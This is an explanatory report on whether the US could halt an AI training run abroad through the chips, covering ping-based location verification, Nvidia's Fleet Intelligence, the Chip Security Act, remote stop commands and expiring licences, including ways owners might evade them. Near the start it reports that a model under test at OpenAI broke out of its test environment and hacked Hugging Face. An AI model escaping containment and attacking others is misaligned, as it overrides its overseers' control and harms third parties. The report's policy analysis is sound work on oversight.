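# Remote disablement and location verification in AI chips as a way to halt training abroad

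## What a remote halt would require

Remote disablement means stopping a chip, or reducing its performance, from somewhere else. Location verification means checking where a chip is, whether by sending an inspector or by timing the chip's response to a signal. Both ideas have entered American AI policy because US companies, especially Nvidia, design most of the chips that developers use to train the largest AI models, and many of those chips are now in other countries. If the US government wanted a training project abroad to stop, it might try to enforce that instruction, here called a halt order, through the chips themselves. As of early December 2026, the tools that Nvidia is deploying and Congress is debating locate chips but do not switch them off.

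People want the power to halt training mostly because they worry that a developer could lose control of a very capable system. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Days later, two members of the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A domestic shutdown power raises the question of what to do about clusters overseas, where the same companies could continue the same work.

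### A cluster in Abu Dhabi

Stargate UAE gives a sense of the scale involved. It is a planned 1-gigawatt cluster near Abu Dhabi, the first phase of a campus meant to reach 5 gigawatts, and the Emirati firm G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). A Reuters report in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) put the cost of the cluster at $30 billion. The research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks data centres through satellite images and company disclosures, projects in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* that by early 2028 the site will hold the computing power of about two million H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit. Newer chips each count for several, so the number of physical chips would be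 smaller.)

How much of this exists today is less clear. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reported that in August an executive of Khazna Data Centers, which is building the site, said two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed and the company would hand over capacity before the end of the year. On 18 November, Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction with no computing power running, although the newest satellite image behind that entry is a year old. So the case here is hypothetical. Suppose the gigawatt is finished, the United States approved the export of every chip in it, OpenAI is training its next model there, and Washington orders the run to stop.

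A training run produces a model, which is in effect an enormous collection of numbers. Chips pass text and other data through the model, measure how far the output is from what it should have been, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat this a vast number of times. One chip could not hold a frontier model or finish the arithmetic in a human lifetime, so engineers divide the model and the data among thousands of chips that exchange partial results at every step. Because of this constant exchange, large runs work best when the chips are close together, as The National notes, so a training cluster tends to be one huge building or a few adjacent ones. A run usually takes weeks or even months, according to UA.News' *从石油到人工智能*, a survey of Gulf investment in AI.

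If a large share of the chips in a training run drops out, the rest have to wait. But chips fail often in large clusters, so operators regularly save a copy of the half-trained model, called a checkpoint, and restart from it without the broken machines. A halt order enforced through hardware would therefore have to disable enough of the cluster that the remaining chips would be too slow to be useful. The checkpoint would still be intact, and someone could copy it to another cluster and continue training there.

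Several parties have different kinds of control over such a site. Nvidia designs the chips but sells them through intermediaries. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the company sells to computer makers, who build the chips into machines and sell those to data centres or cloud providers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. G42 probably owns the chips in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the site, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*. The United Arab Emirates is the host state and controls the police, the power grid and the courts. Owner and host are hard to tell apart here because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the country's national security adviser and its president's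 brother.

The US government owns none of this, but it issues export licences through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A licence permits a seller to ship a controlled product to a particular buyer in a particular country, usually with conditions on who may use it and where.

The US government also has legal authority over the operators, which are American companies, so an order to halt training in Abu Dhabi could go to OpenAI's headquarters. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new models from the AI company Anthropic. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and it suspended access for everybody until the department lifted the controls later that month, Roll Call reported. That order concerned access to finished models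 and did not stop any training, but it took effect through a company subject to American law, without anyone touching a chip. Hardware enforcement matters only when the people operating the machines refuse to comply, or when somebody else has taken the machines over.

### The five steps

To enforce a halt order through the chips, the United States would have to identify the right ones, locate them, have the authority to act, disable them, and keep them disabled while the order stands. Some of these steps are much further developed than others.

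Modern AI chips can already identify themselves by producing an attestation, a signed proof of the chip's identity and of the software it runs, made with a secret key inside the chip. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described this in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* as a standard feature of current hardware. A halt would require identification because the same model of chip that trains a frontier system in Abu Dhabi is also used by banks and universities elsewhere. Without a way to tell individual chips apart, a halt order would affect them all.

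Location verification is already being deployed, but it covers few chips. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for confirming the identity and location of chips for BIS audits. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips worldwide so far, while the Emirati deal with the Trump administration allows imports of up to 500,000 a year, according to The Decoder. Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It is also unclear whether the requirement would apply to Stargate UAE, because it has an Emirati owner and American operators. The Chip Security Act, which would legally require chipmakers to track their chips' location,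 is still a bill, but a Senate version of the annual defence legislation includes it, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*.

The Commerce Department can block or allow exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. That power covers shipments, but a remote halt would also require the power to stop computation on chips that left the country lawfully two years ago. Even a more modest extension, the department's new rules on remote access to chips, has prompted calls for new law. Nvidia is applying those rules while supporting a statute to authorise them.

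The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill from Lieu and Moran, is the proposal that sounds most like a halt order. It would apply to models that cost $100 million or more to train (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*), and a company that defied a shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their own models. In debates about chips, by contrast, "kill switch" usually means remote disablement, often with the implication that the owner never agreed to it. Such a law might well reach OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, but it is hard to see how it would reach G42, which is neither American nor the developer.

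Remote disablement is only a proposal. Nvidia has stated that its chips contain no kill switches, and it considers them a bad idea, according to Transformer. The company says Fleet Intelligence verifies a chip's identity and location but does not stop it from running. Researchers have suggested designs such as the expiring licence, a signed permission that a chip needs to keep working after a set time or amount of use. No government requires one, and Nvidia does not offer one as a means of enforcing a halt.

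Keeping the chips disabled is at the same stage and is probably the harder problem, because the owner has the hardware in its own building, along with engineers and a strong motive to get it running again. If those engineers can reverse a shutdown in a week, the project loses that week and any work done since the last checkpoint, which is a minor setback for a four-month training run.

### Smuggling, forbidden customers and defiance

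Unwanted uses of American chips pose at least three different problems, though people debating chip controls publicly tend to treat them as one. A tool that solves one of these problems can be useless against another.

Most of the present effort addresses smuggling. A chip exported from the United States to an approved buyer ends up with someone else, usually in China, which export officials call diversion. The Justice Department has brought roughly six such cases, according to GZERO Media. In one of them, prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Super Micro with routing $510 million worth of machines to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. The smugglers allegedly set up dummy servers to show American inspectors and used a hairdryer to loosen labels and serial numbers. Prosecutors have also accused some inspectors of working with smugglers. Huang, who once maintained there was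 no evidence of diversion, told the Senate on 3 December that he believes smuggling is happening.

Location verification is well suited to detecting chip smuggling, where nobody knows where the chip is and inspectors usually rely on a serial number on a box, which is easy to fake. A dummy server can't pass the check because it lacks the key needed to sign the message. The check can show BIS which reseller to cut off, though it won't recover a chip that has already reached Shenzhen, and it doesn't require any ability to disable chips.

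The second problem is the forbidden customer. A Chinese company can rent chips over the internet while they stay where their licence says they should be, so the chips would pass every location check. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the committee, complaining at the same hearing that Chinese developers were using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. On 17 November the Commerce Department said that it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries, including those three. The authorities need to know who the customer is, and the remedy is for the cloud company to close the account.

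A single case can involve doubts about both where chips are and who is using them. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, joined Nvidia's partner programme in 2023 and named the Chinese firm Alibaba as one of its main partners, which raises the question of who was using its machines. GZERO Media reports that the company also allegedly acquired servers that ended up at a technology company in Shanghai. Fleet Intelligence could have helped locate those servers, but it would have revealed nothing about who was renting the rest.

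A halt order abroad would mostly have to deal with defiance, where the chips are lawful and at a known address but their operator or host state refuses to obey, as in the Abu Dhabi example. That site is easy to find. Epoch AI tracks it by satellite, and The Straits Times reported that in April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purporting to show its location. If every chip in the building ran Fleet Intelligence, the tool would correctly show that all of them were in Abu Dhabi, but that would not stop the training.

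Location could matter again later if an owner defied the order and began to move the machines. This is plausible, since the Emirati authorities are already considering spreading the wider campus over many sites, some of them underground, to protect it from Iranian missiles. But tracking chips after an order has failed would only support the halt. The halt itself depends on disabling the chips and keeping them disabled, and nothing has been deployed to do either.

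A search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no American official proposing to enforce a halt order through chips, though it could have missed a proposal that got little attention. The concerns Scott listed when opening the hearing were smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access. The Kill Switch Act works through the developer. International Business Times UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* reports that a bill associated with Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would pause data centre construction in the United States and restrict exports of AI chips. Export restrictions withhold new chips but leave existing ones running.

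Withholding chips gives leverage over a country like the UAE, which agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to chips. It would hurt most while Stargate UAE is half built and waiting for deliveries. But it is poorly suited to stopping a particular training run, because the chips for that run have already arrived, and a run with a few months left could finish before the missing shipments had any effect.

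## How a chip's location is verified

Today, the most American officials can hope to learn from the hardware of a chip already abroad is its location. They could also check the location by sending an inspector or asking the owner to swear to an address, but most recent interest is in timing how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Engineers call this delay-based or ping-based verification (a ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to see how quickly it responds). IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) set out a basic design, and later proposals have built on it.

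### Timing a chip's reply

The check starts at a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The server generates a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back. When the signature arrives, the server stops the clock, checks that the signature is genuine and converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance between the server and the chip.

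The number has to be new each time. Otherwise the owner could record a chip's answer once and replay it from a computer near the landmark. Without the signature, any computer could answer in the chip's place.

Attestation is used here only to prove the chip's identity. An advanced chip holds a private key in an isolated part of its hardware, according to *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a brief from GeoComply, which sells location checks and wants Congress to pass the bill. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to produce one. A valid signature therefore shows that one particular chip signed the number.

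Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, roughly two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, which works out at 200 km per millisecond. The server's clock covers the journey in both directions, so only half of the time counts towards the distance:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance between the chip and the landmark, v is the signal speed and t is the round-trip time. Each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 km of distance. If t includes the time the chip spends computing its signature, a chip that takes five milliseconds to sign could appear to be up to 500 km farther away. In GeoComply's version, the chip first signs to open a secure connection, and the server then times its pings over that connection, which should keep the signing time out of the measurement.

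Suppose a landmark in Singapore sends a challenge to a chip whose owner says it is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, and the reply arrives 8 milliseconds later. The chip must then be within 800 km of Singapore. That area includes much of Malaysia and Sumatra, so the reply doesn't confirm that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur. It does rule out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

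Near a border, one landmark is often too few. For example, suppose a straight border runs from north to south, and two landmarks 600 km apart are both 200 km west of it, on the permitted side. The northern landmark gets its reply in 3 milliseconds and the southern one in 3.5, so the chip is within 300 km of the first and 350 km of the second. Both circles extend across the border, so neither measurement alone is enough to rule out the forbidden country. But the chip has to be inside both circles, and they overlap only in a thin lens between the two landmarks, about 50 km from north to south and 250 km from east to west. The eastern tip of the lens is 75 km short of the border, so the chip must be on the permitted side.

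### Why a chip can look farther away but not nearer

An owner trying to fake a chip's location can easily delay its reply to a landmark, but speeding the reply up is much harder. People usually fake their location online by routing traffic through a computer somewhere else, and a smuggler could try this by renting a relay next to the Singapore landmark. The relay would receive the challenge almost at once, but without the key it would have to forward the number to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The round trip would still take at least 26 milliseconds.

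A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is close by. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away, the network is congested, or the owner is holding the replies back. So a verifier can prove that a chip is within 800 km of Singapore, and hence outside China, but can't prove by timing alone that a chip is inside China.

This is a smaller problem for export controls than it sounds, because a government can require owners to prove that their chips are in permitted areas. Investigators can then look into any chip whose owner fails to do so. IAPS describes the method similarly, as a way for owners to make claims about their chips that others can check.

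Chips that are where their owners say they are often respond slowly too, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. In one example from IAPS, data going from Moscow to a server in New York might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km between two points about 7,500 km apart. Even with no other delays, a landmark timing that route could not rule out a chip nearly 50% farther away than the real one. Congestion and the equipment inside the data centre add more delay.

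The verifier also has to decide what signal speed to assume. Radio and satellite links carry signals at close to 300,000 km per second, so an owner with such a link could keep a chip farther away than a limit based on fibre speed would allow. Assuming the vacuum speed of light prevents this but makes every circle 50% wider. In the border example, the two circles would grow to 450 and 525 km, and their overlap would reach about 180 km into the forbidden country. The same chip would then fail the check, even though it is in a permitted country and its reply times are unchanged. After some experiments with real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought such failures might occur in more than half of cases.

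A verifier could instead calibrate the system by measuring how long traffic usually takes between landmarks in a region and converting time into distance at that slower speed. This makes the estimates tighter but also makes cheating possible. An owner with access to dark fibre (cable that carries no other traffic) can avoid the detours and congestion that the calibration assumes, and so make a chip look nearer than it is. The verifier can rule this out only by assuming that signals travel at the physical limit, but under that assumption chips that are where their owners say they are fail the check most often.

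Precision depends mostly on how many landmarks there are and how close they are to the chip. IAPS estimates a margin of error between about 10 km and 1,000 km, and cites research in which the typical error was below 10 km with excellent landmark coverage. The landmarks' own locations also need checking, because a landmark that isn't where the verifier thinks it is would distort every measurement that relies on it. GeoComply proposes that landmarks ping one another regularly, so that their neighbours' timings would reveal any that are in the wrong place.

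All of this assumes that the key stays inside the chip. An owner who could read the key out could copy it to an ordinary server beside the landmark, and that server would answer on time while the chip was in another country. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that people with physical access to a GPU (a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI) may be able to do this. They propose recognising each chip by peculiarities of its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

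How much these weaknesses matter depends on who is trying to cheat. IAPS distinguishes three kinds of adversary: companies, such as American technology firms, that would spend little on cheating and fear getting caught; shell companies that would spend more but want to stay hidden; and hostile states that would spend heavily and not care about being discovered. It expects delay-based checks to deter most adversaries from trying. If regulators also kept a central register of each chip's buyer and intended location, faking locations on a large scale would probably be impractical for anyone but a state. IAPS thinks the system would need provable security to withstand a state that didn't mind discovery, and nobody has yet built that for this purpose. A government that openly defied a halt order would be this kind of adversary.

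### Inspectors, sworn statements and satellites

The pending Chip Security Act would let chipmakers use methods other than timing signals. In its estimate of the bill's cost to the government, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible ways to comply. A legal attestation is a company's sworn statement, not the signed proof that a chip produces. Satellite positioning is another candidate.

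The accuracy ranges in the table for timing and satellites, and the price of faking a satellite signal, are from IAPS.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Intrusiveness | Ways to deceive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | About 10 to 1,000 km | Low for each check, once landmarks exist | Slight: shows a rough area | Copy the key, or beat the assumed signal speed |
| Site inspection | Exact, on the day of the visit | High: staff and travel | High: outsiders enter the building | Dummy machines, corrupt inspectors |
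| Sworn declaration | As good as the owner's word | Very low | Slight | Lie |
| Satellite positioning | About 3 to 100 m in good conditions | A receiver and antenna | High: shows the exact position | Transmit a false signal, for about $200 |

Satellite positioning is the most precise electronic method, but it is poorly suited to verifying a chip's location. GPS signals are weak and may not reach a chip inside a data centre full of metal and radio interference. They are also easy to fake. IAPS recounts that researchers at the University of Texas at Austin once used a false signal to steer an $80 million yacht off course, and the ship's instruments detected nothing wrong. Encrypted satellite signals are mostly for military use, and receivers that resist fake signals usually need extra antennas or other parts that would be hard to fit on a crowded chip.

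An inspector can read a serial number and confirm that a machine is real, which makes a visit the most informative check on any single day, but a visit can't show whether the machine stays there afterwards. According to GeoComply, the news site The Information reported in December 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used chips from data centres in unnamed countries, where the machines passed inspection by server companies before someone dismantled them and shipped them to China. A landmark server could have repeated its check every hour. It couldn't have located the chips while they were in crates, since a chip without power can't answer, but the missing replies would have been a reason to send an inspector back.

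Visits also take a lot of labour, so IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends keeping them for high-risk exports. A video tour, in which the auditor tells the owner where to point the camera, is cheaper, but the owner could stage it or use AI to fabricate the footage.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, is the most systematic comparison of verification methods. Feldgoise explained how it was done in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The paper compares physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and three kinds of geolocation: satellite positioning, timed pings and guesses based on the networks a chip connects to. It required a method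 to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria. Every other method was too insecure, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios for those two methods, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is plausible because an additional inspection costs about as much as the previous one, while an additional ping costs almost nothing once the servers are running. CSET nevertheless concluded that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections, which are needed to find out why a chip has stopped responding to pings.

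The result holds across 10 million modeled scenarios, which makes it more robust than a single estimate, but it still comes from a model. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have diverted, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that it makes a big difference whether half or 90 percent of the total is hidden. The study also measures success by diverted chips found, which is the right measure for smuggling but has no bearing on a cluster whose location is already known.

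Two IAPS estimates put the cost of a timing system far below that of a cluster like Stargate UAE. In 2024 IAPS thought that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The other estimate, reported by Transformer, is that the scheme would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. CBO expects that under the bill BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031, to write the rules, process licence applications, find unlicensed exporters and report to Congress.

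Verifiers might not have to build the landmarks themselves. Transformer reported a successful demonstration of delay-based verification on Nvidia H100s using servers rented on demand from Google Cloud Run. The article gave no error rates, so it is better evidence that current chips can answer such a challenge than that they can be located precisely in ordinary use.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

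In December 2025 TRT World reported, citing people familiar with the technology, that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own version of the timing method in recent months. Customers would install it as an optional software update. It would use the chips' confidential-computing features, which protect data while a chip is working on it, and measure communication delays to servers that Nvidia runs. It would come first to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while the company looked into supporting the older Hopper (which includes the H100) and Ampere generations. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which relayed a Reuters report, put the accuracy at roughly that of other internet-based location services, good enough to indicate the country.

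Nvidia's own announcement that month described an opt-in maintenance service that would help data centres watch for power spikes, overheating and faulty connections between chips, using a program whose source code anyone could read. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that an opt-in tool may not do much against smugglers. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but didn't say whether it would work against smuggling.

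Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, free of charge, for Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin systems, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The customer installs an agent, a small background program, on each machine that contains GPUs. The agent collects readings and sends them to NGC, Nvidia's cloud platform, where the customer can view them on a dashboard. According to TechSpot, the dashboard shows hardware health, energy efficiency and the physical location of the chips, among other things, for the whole fleet or for a single machine. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* describes the agent as read-only, meaning it takes measurements without changing the machine's setup.

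The customer can see the data, which is stored on Nvidia's servers. The US government is involved through audits, which Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds outside the United States is meant to support. Neither CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* nor TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* mentions a continuous feed to the government. Nvidia also said it would visit customers' sites after delivery, so its approach roughly matches the combination of pings and inspections that CSET recommended.

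In this arrangement, Nvidia, which sold the chips, also runs the servers that time their replies and stores the results. An auditor who wanted independent evidence would need landmark servers that someone else controlled.

Nvidia says in its installation instructions that attestation within Fleet Intelligence works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, and that older Hopper chips run the agent without it. An H100, which is a Hopper chip, therefore appears on the dashboard without the signed proof of identity that makes the timing method hard to fool, so a dishonest operator could more easily report one that doesn't exist. The demonstration that Transformer reported used H100s, so the limit seems to be in Nvidia's software rather than the chip.

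A customer can almost certainly turn the tool off. Installing the agent requires administrator rights on the machine, and anyone with those rights can normally remove a program or block its connection to the outside. The published descriptions give no sign that a chip needs the agent to run. Neoclouds that Nvidia now requires to use the tool would presumably break their terms with the company if they removed the agent.

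The tool also covers relatively few chips. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, roughly four times as many as Fleet Intelligence covers. Smuggled chips are presumably the least likely to be running it.

### Whether chipmakers could do it for every chip

Nvidia now requires some of its customers to verify their chips' locations, but whether the industry could meet a legal mandate is still disputed. The Chip Security Act's sponsors said when they introduced it in May 2025 that the technology already existed. Two months later, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of technical feasibility before the bill advanced, Transformer reported. In March 2026 the association opposed the bill, calling its requirements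 new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account. He said Nvidia's representatives had readily agreed, in private technical discussions, that the company could comply with the bill's anti-smuggling measures. He added that they never put this in writing and that he didn't ask them why the company wasn't doing so voluntarily. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. When the magazine asked in early October, Nvidia avoided the question and sent a statement calling the diversion of controlled American products insignificant, Infobae reported.

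Foster's account of those conversations is weak evidence on its own, because he wants the bill to pass and no one else has given an account of them. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds is better evidence, because Nvidia probably wouldn't offer Fleet Intelligence to BIS auditors if it couldn't roughly locate a recent Nvidia chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* also describes satellite positioning, pings and geofencing (limiting what a chip does outside a set area) as relatively mature techniques.

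But the association's objection also applies to the other chipmakers it represents, whose products may not have the same security features. A mandate would also have to work on owners who don't want to take part, and Nvidia's service has hardly been tested on them because it is opt-in.

Part of the disagreement is about time, because the bill would give companies 180 days and major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, replied in Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key, so the company would need only new software. IAPS estimated that rolling it out could take as little as six months. If Petrie is right, the longer timetable applies mainly to companies whose chips have no such key.

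*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale because chips are installed in servers inside opaque data centres. Attestation mostly answers this objection, since the chip itself provides the signature, whichever server it is in. The article also argues that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, and no timing check can show whether the user is a forbidden customer.

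### What location data would add to a halt

If the US government ordered a training run at Stargate UAE to stop, the chips there could keep answering a landmark server in Dubai whether they were training or idle, so their replies wouldn't show whether the operator had obeyed. Fleet Intelligence also reports power use, which would be more useful because a cluster uses far more power when training than when idle. An operator that had obeyed could show the Commerce Department the drop in power use as evidence, but one that intended to keep training would have a strong reason to remove the Fleet Intelligence agent first.

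Location data could reveal that somebody was moving the chips. IAPS suggests recording how long each chip normally takes to reply and investigating if that time changes. A chip that used to answer in 2 milliseconds and now takes 20 has probably been moved, though a change in the network could also explain the delay. Short moves would be much harder to detect, because taking a machine 50 km farther from the landmark adds about half a millisecond to the round trip, which ordinary congestion could hide. If the Emirati authorities dispersed the campus over many sites, as they are considering, timing might not reveal which chips had gone where.

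Chips might also stop responding. A single unresponsive chip has probably broken down, but if tens of thousands stopped responding within an hour, someone most likely did it deliberately. Officials in Washington wouldn't know whether the operator had shut the cluster down as instructed or had cut the building's outside connection and kept training. Training could continue without that connection because the chips exchange their results with one another inside the building. Officials would need satellite images, records of power use or people at the site to tell which had happened.

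Evidence of this kind could still help Washington decide whether to press the operator, withhold the next shipment or send inspectors, but it wouldn't interrupt the training run. IAPS discusses a further step, in which a chip that can't verify its location would shut down or exchange data with other chips more slowly. The chip would need a mechanism that acts on the result of the check. Infobae notes that the Chip Security Act would let the authorities find a diverted chip but not deactivate it.

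## How a chip could be switched off from afar

Engineers have two basic ways to make a chip stop on an instruction from Washington. One is a stop command, which works only if the chip receives it. The other is an expiring licence that somebody has to keep renewing. The chip stops when a renewal doesn't arrive.

An owner who wants to defy a shutdown can disconnect the cluster from outside networks. A stop command then can't reach the chips, so they keep running. Licence renewals can't reach them either, so chips that need a licence stop when it runs out. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call a licence that lapses the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, since the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip. Engineers call such a device a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding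 for the train to move.

### Stop commands

A stop command could reach the chips in one building within seconds without affecting those at a bank or university elsewhere. Because chips would stop only on command, an accidental network failure wouldn't shut them down. Makers of other expensive machines already have similar controls.

CNN's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (2022) reported that Russian troops had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol and sent some of it to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. The thieves couldn't start the combine harvesters there because someone had locked them remotely. CNN's source, who knew the dealership, said the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock.

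The other well-known case involves chipmaking machines. Bloomberg's *ASML and TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Dutch company ASML could remotely shut down its most advanced machines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. ASML had assured Dutch officials of this when they discussed the threat of an invasion. Nobody is known to have used this ability, so there is no public evidence of how well it would work against someone trying to keep the machines running.

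Both cases are quite different from a data centre whose owner intends to defy the order. Such an owner would know in advance which company could send the command, and would block its messages. The men who took the harvesters apparently didn't expect a lock. In Taiwan, the owner and the vendor would probably both want the machines off, to keep them from an invader. A halt in Abu Dhabi could resemble the Taiwan case if somebody had seized the site from its lawful owner.

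A chip's owner could block "off" signals from outside with little disruption, because a training run doesn't need an outside connection. Putting a radio receiver inside each chip wouldn't solve the problem. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that no "off" signal reliably reaches chips that are offline, physically shielded and in an unknown place.

Someone without authorization might also send a stop command. In their work on flexible guarantees, Petrie and his co-authors propose sealing each chip in an enclosure that could destroy it, by blowing microscopic fuses, if anyone broke in. They keep this mechanism separate from every part that communicates, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

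### The parts of an expiring licence

Two reports from January 2024 brought expiring licences into the debate about export controls. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed an "operating licence" for data-centre chips and compared it to the product keys that unlock commercial software. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues described a similar mechanism, which they called offline licensing, in a report published by the research organisation RAND. Both reports were broad surveys. A few months later, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) worked out the simplest version he could, one that might run on chips already sold. It would be part of the chip's firmware, the low-level code that controls how a device starts and operates.

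The licence is useless if the owner can replace that code. Many chips already prevent this with secure boot. When the power comes on, a protected circuit checks that the firmware carries the chipmaker's signature, and the chip won't start without it. But old firmware is validly signed too, including versions from before licences existed. So the chip also needs rollback protection, a counter that records the lowest version allowed and can only go up. Once the counter has passed the last version without a licence check, the owner can't reinstall it or anything older. The owner can prove this to a regulator with an attestation. The chipmaker has to test each release carefully, because an owner who finds a flawed version can stay on it indefinitely.

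Each licence is a small signed file containing one chip's identity, a licence number and an amount of use. The chip checks that the identity is its own, that the number is higher than any it has used before, that the amount makes sense and that the signature is genuine. It then records the number, so that the owner cannot use the file again, and adds the amount to its allowance.

Petrie measures a chip's use in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace its work. His sample licence allows 10^15 of them, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100. The allowance falls as the chip works, and at zero the chip halts and checks for another licence. Any allowance left over is lost when the chip loses power, because preserving it would require memory that the chip could rewrite and the owner couldn't. An expiry date would be easier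 to understand, but the chip would need a clock that kept time with the power off, and the owner would have a strong reason to set it back.

The signature comes from an issuing key, a secret number held by whoever decides which chips may run. The chip contains only the matching public key, so taking it apart would not help anyone forge a licence, but anyone who stole the issuing key could sign as many licences as they liked. Petrie would give the issuing key to a regulator, because a chipmaker might be reluctant to refuse its own customers, and let the chipmaker distribute the signed files. The chipmaker could still remove the licence check altogether, because it holds a separate key that signs the firmware.

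Several governments could hold the keys for issuing licences. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that accept a licence from any one of a group of governments, and others that need signatures from most or all of them. In the Abu Dhabi example, if an Emirati signature were enough, the US government couldn't halt the run by withholding its own. If the chips needed both signatures, the Emirati government could also stop the cluster, which might make the arrangement easier for it to accept.

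Renewal could be mostly automatic. The owner's software would request a new licence, and the regulator would confirm that the owner is still authorised and send back a signed licence. The chips would not need an internet connection, because the owner could email the regulator a list of their identities and carry the licences into the building on a storage device. The regulator would enforce a halt by no longer signing licences.

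An owner who expected the regulator to stop issuing licences could stockpile them in advance. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for an attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. In his later design, each request includes a new random number, and only a licence signed for that number works. Owners could then stockpile little, as long as the regulator limits how much use each licence grants.

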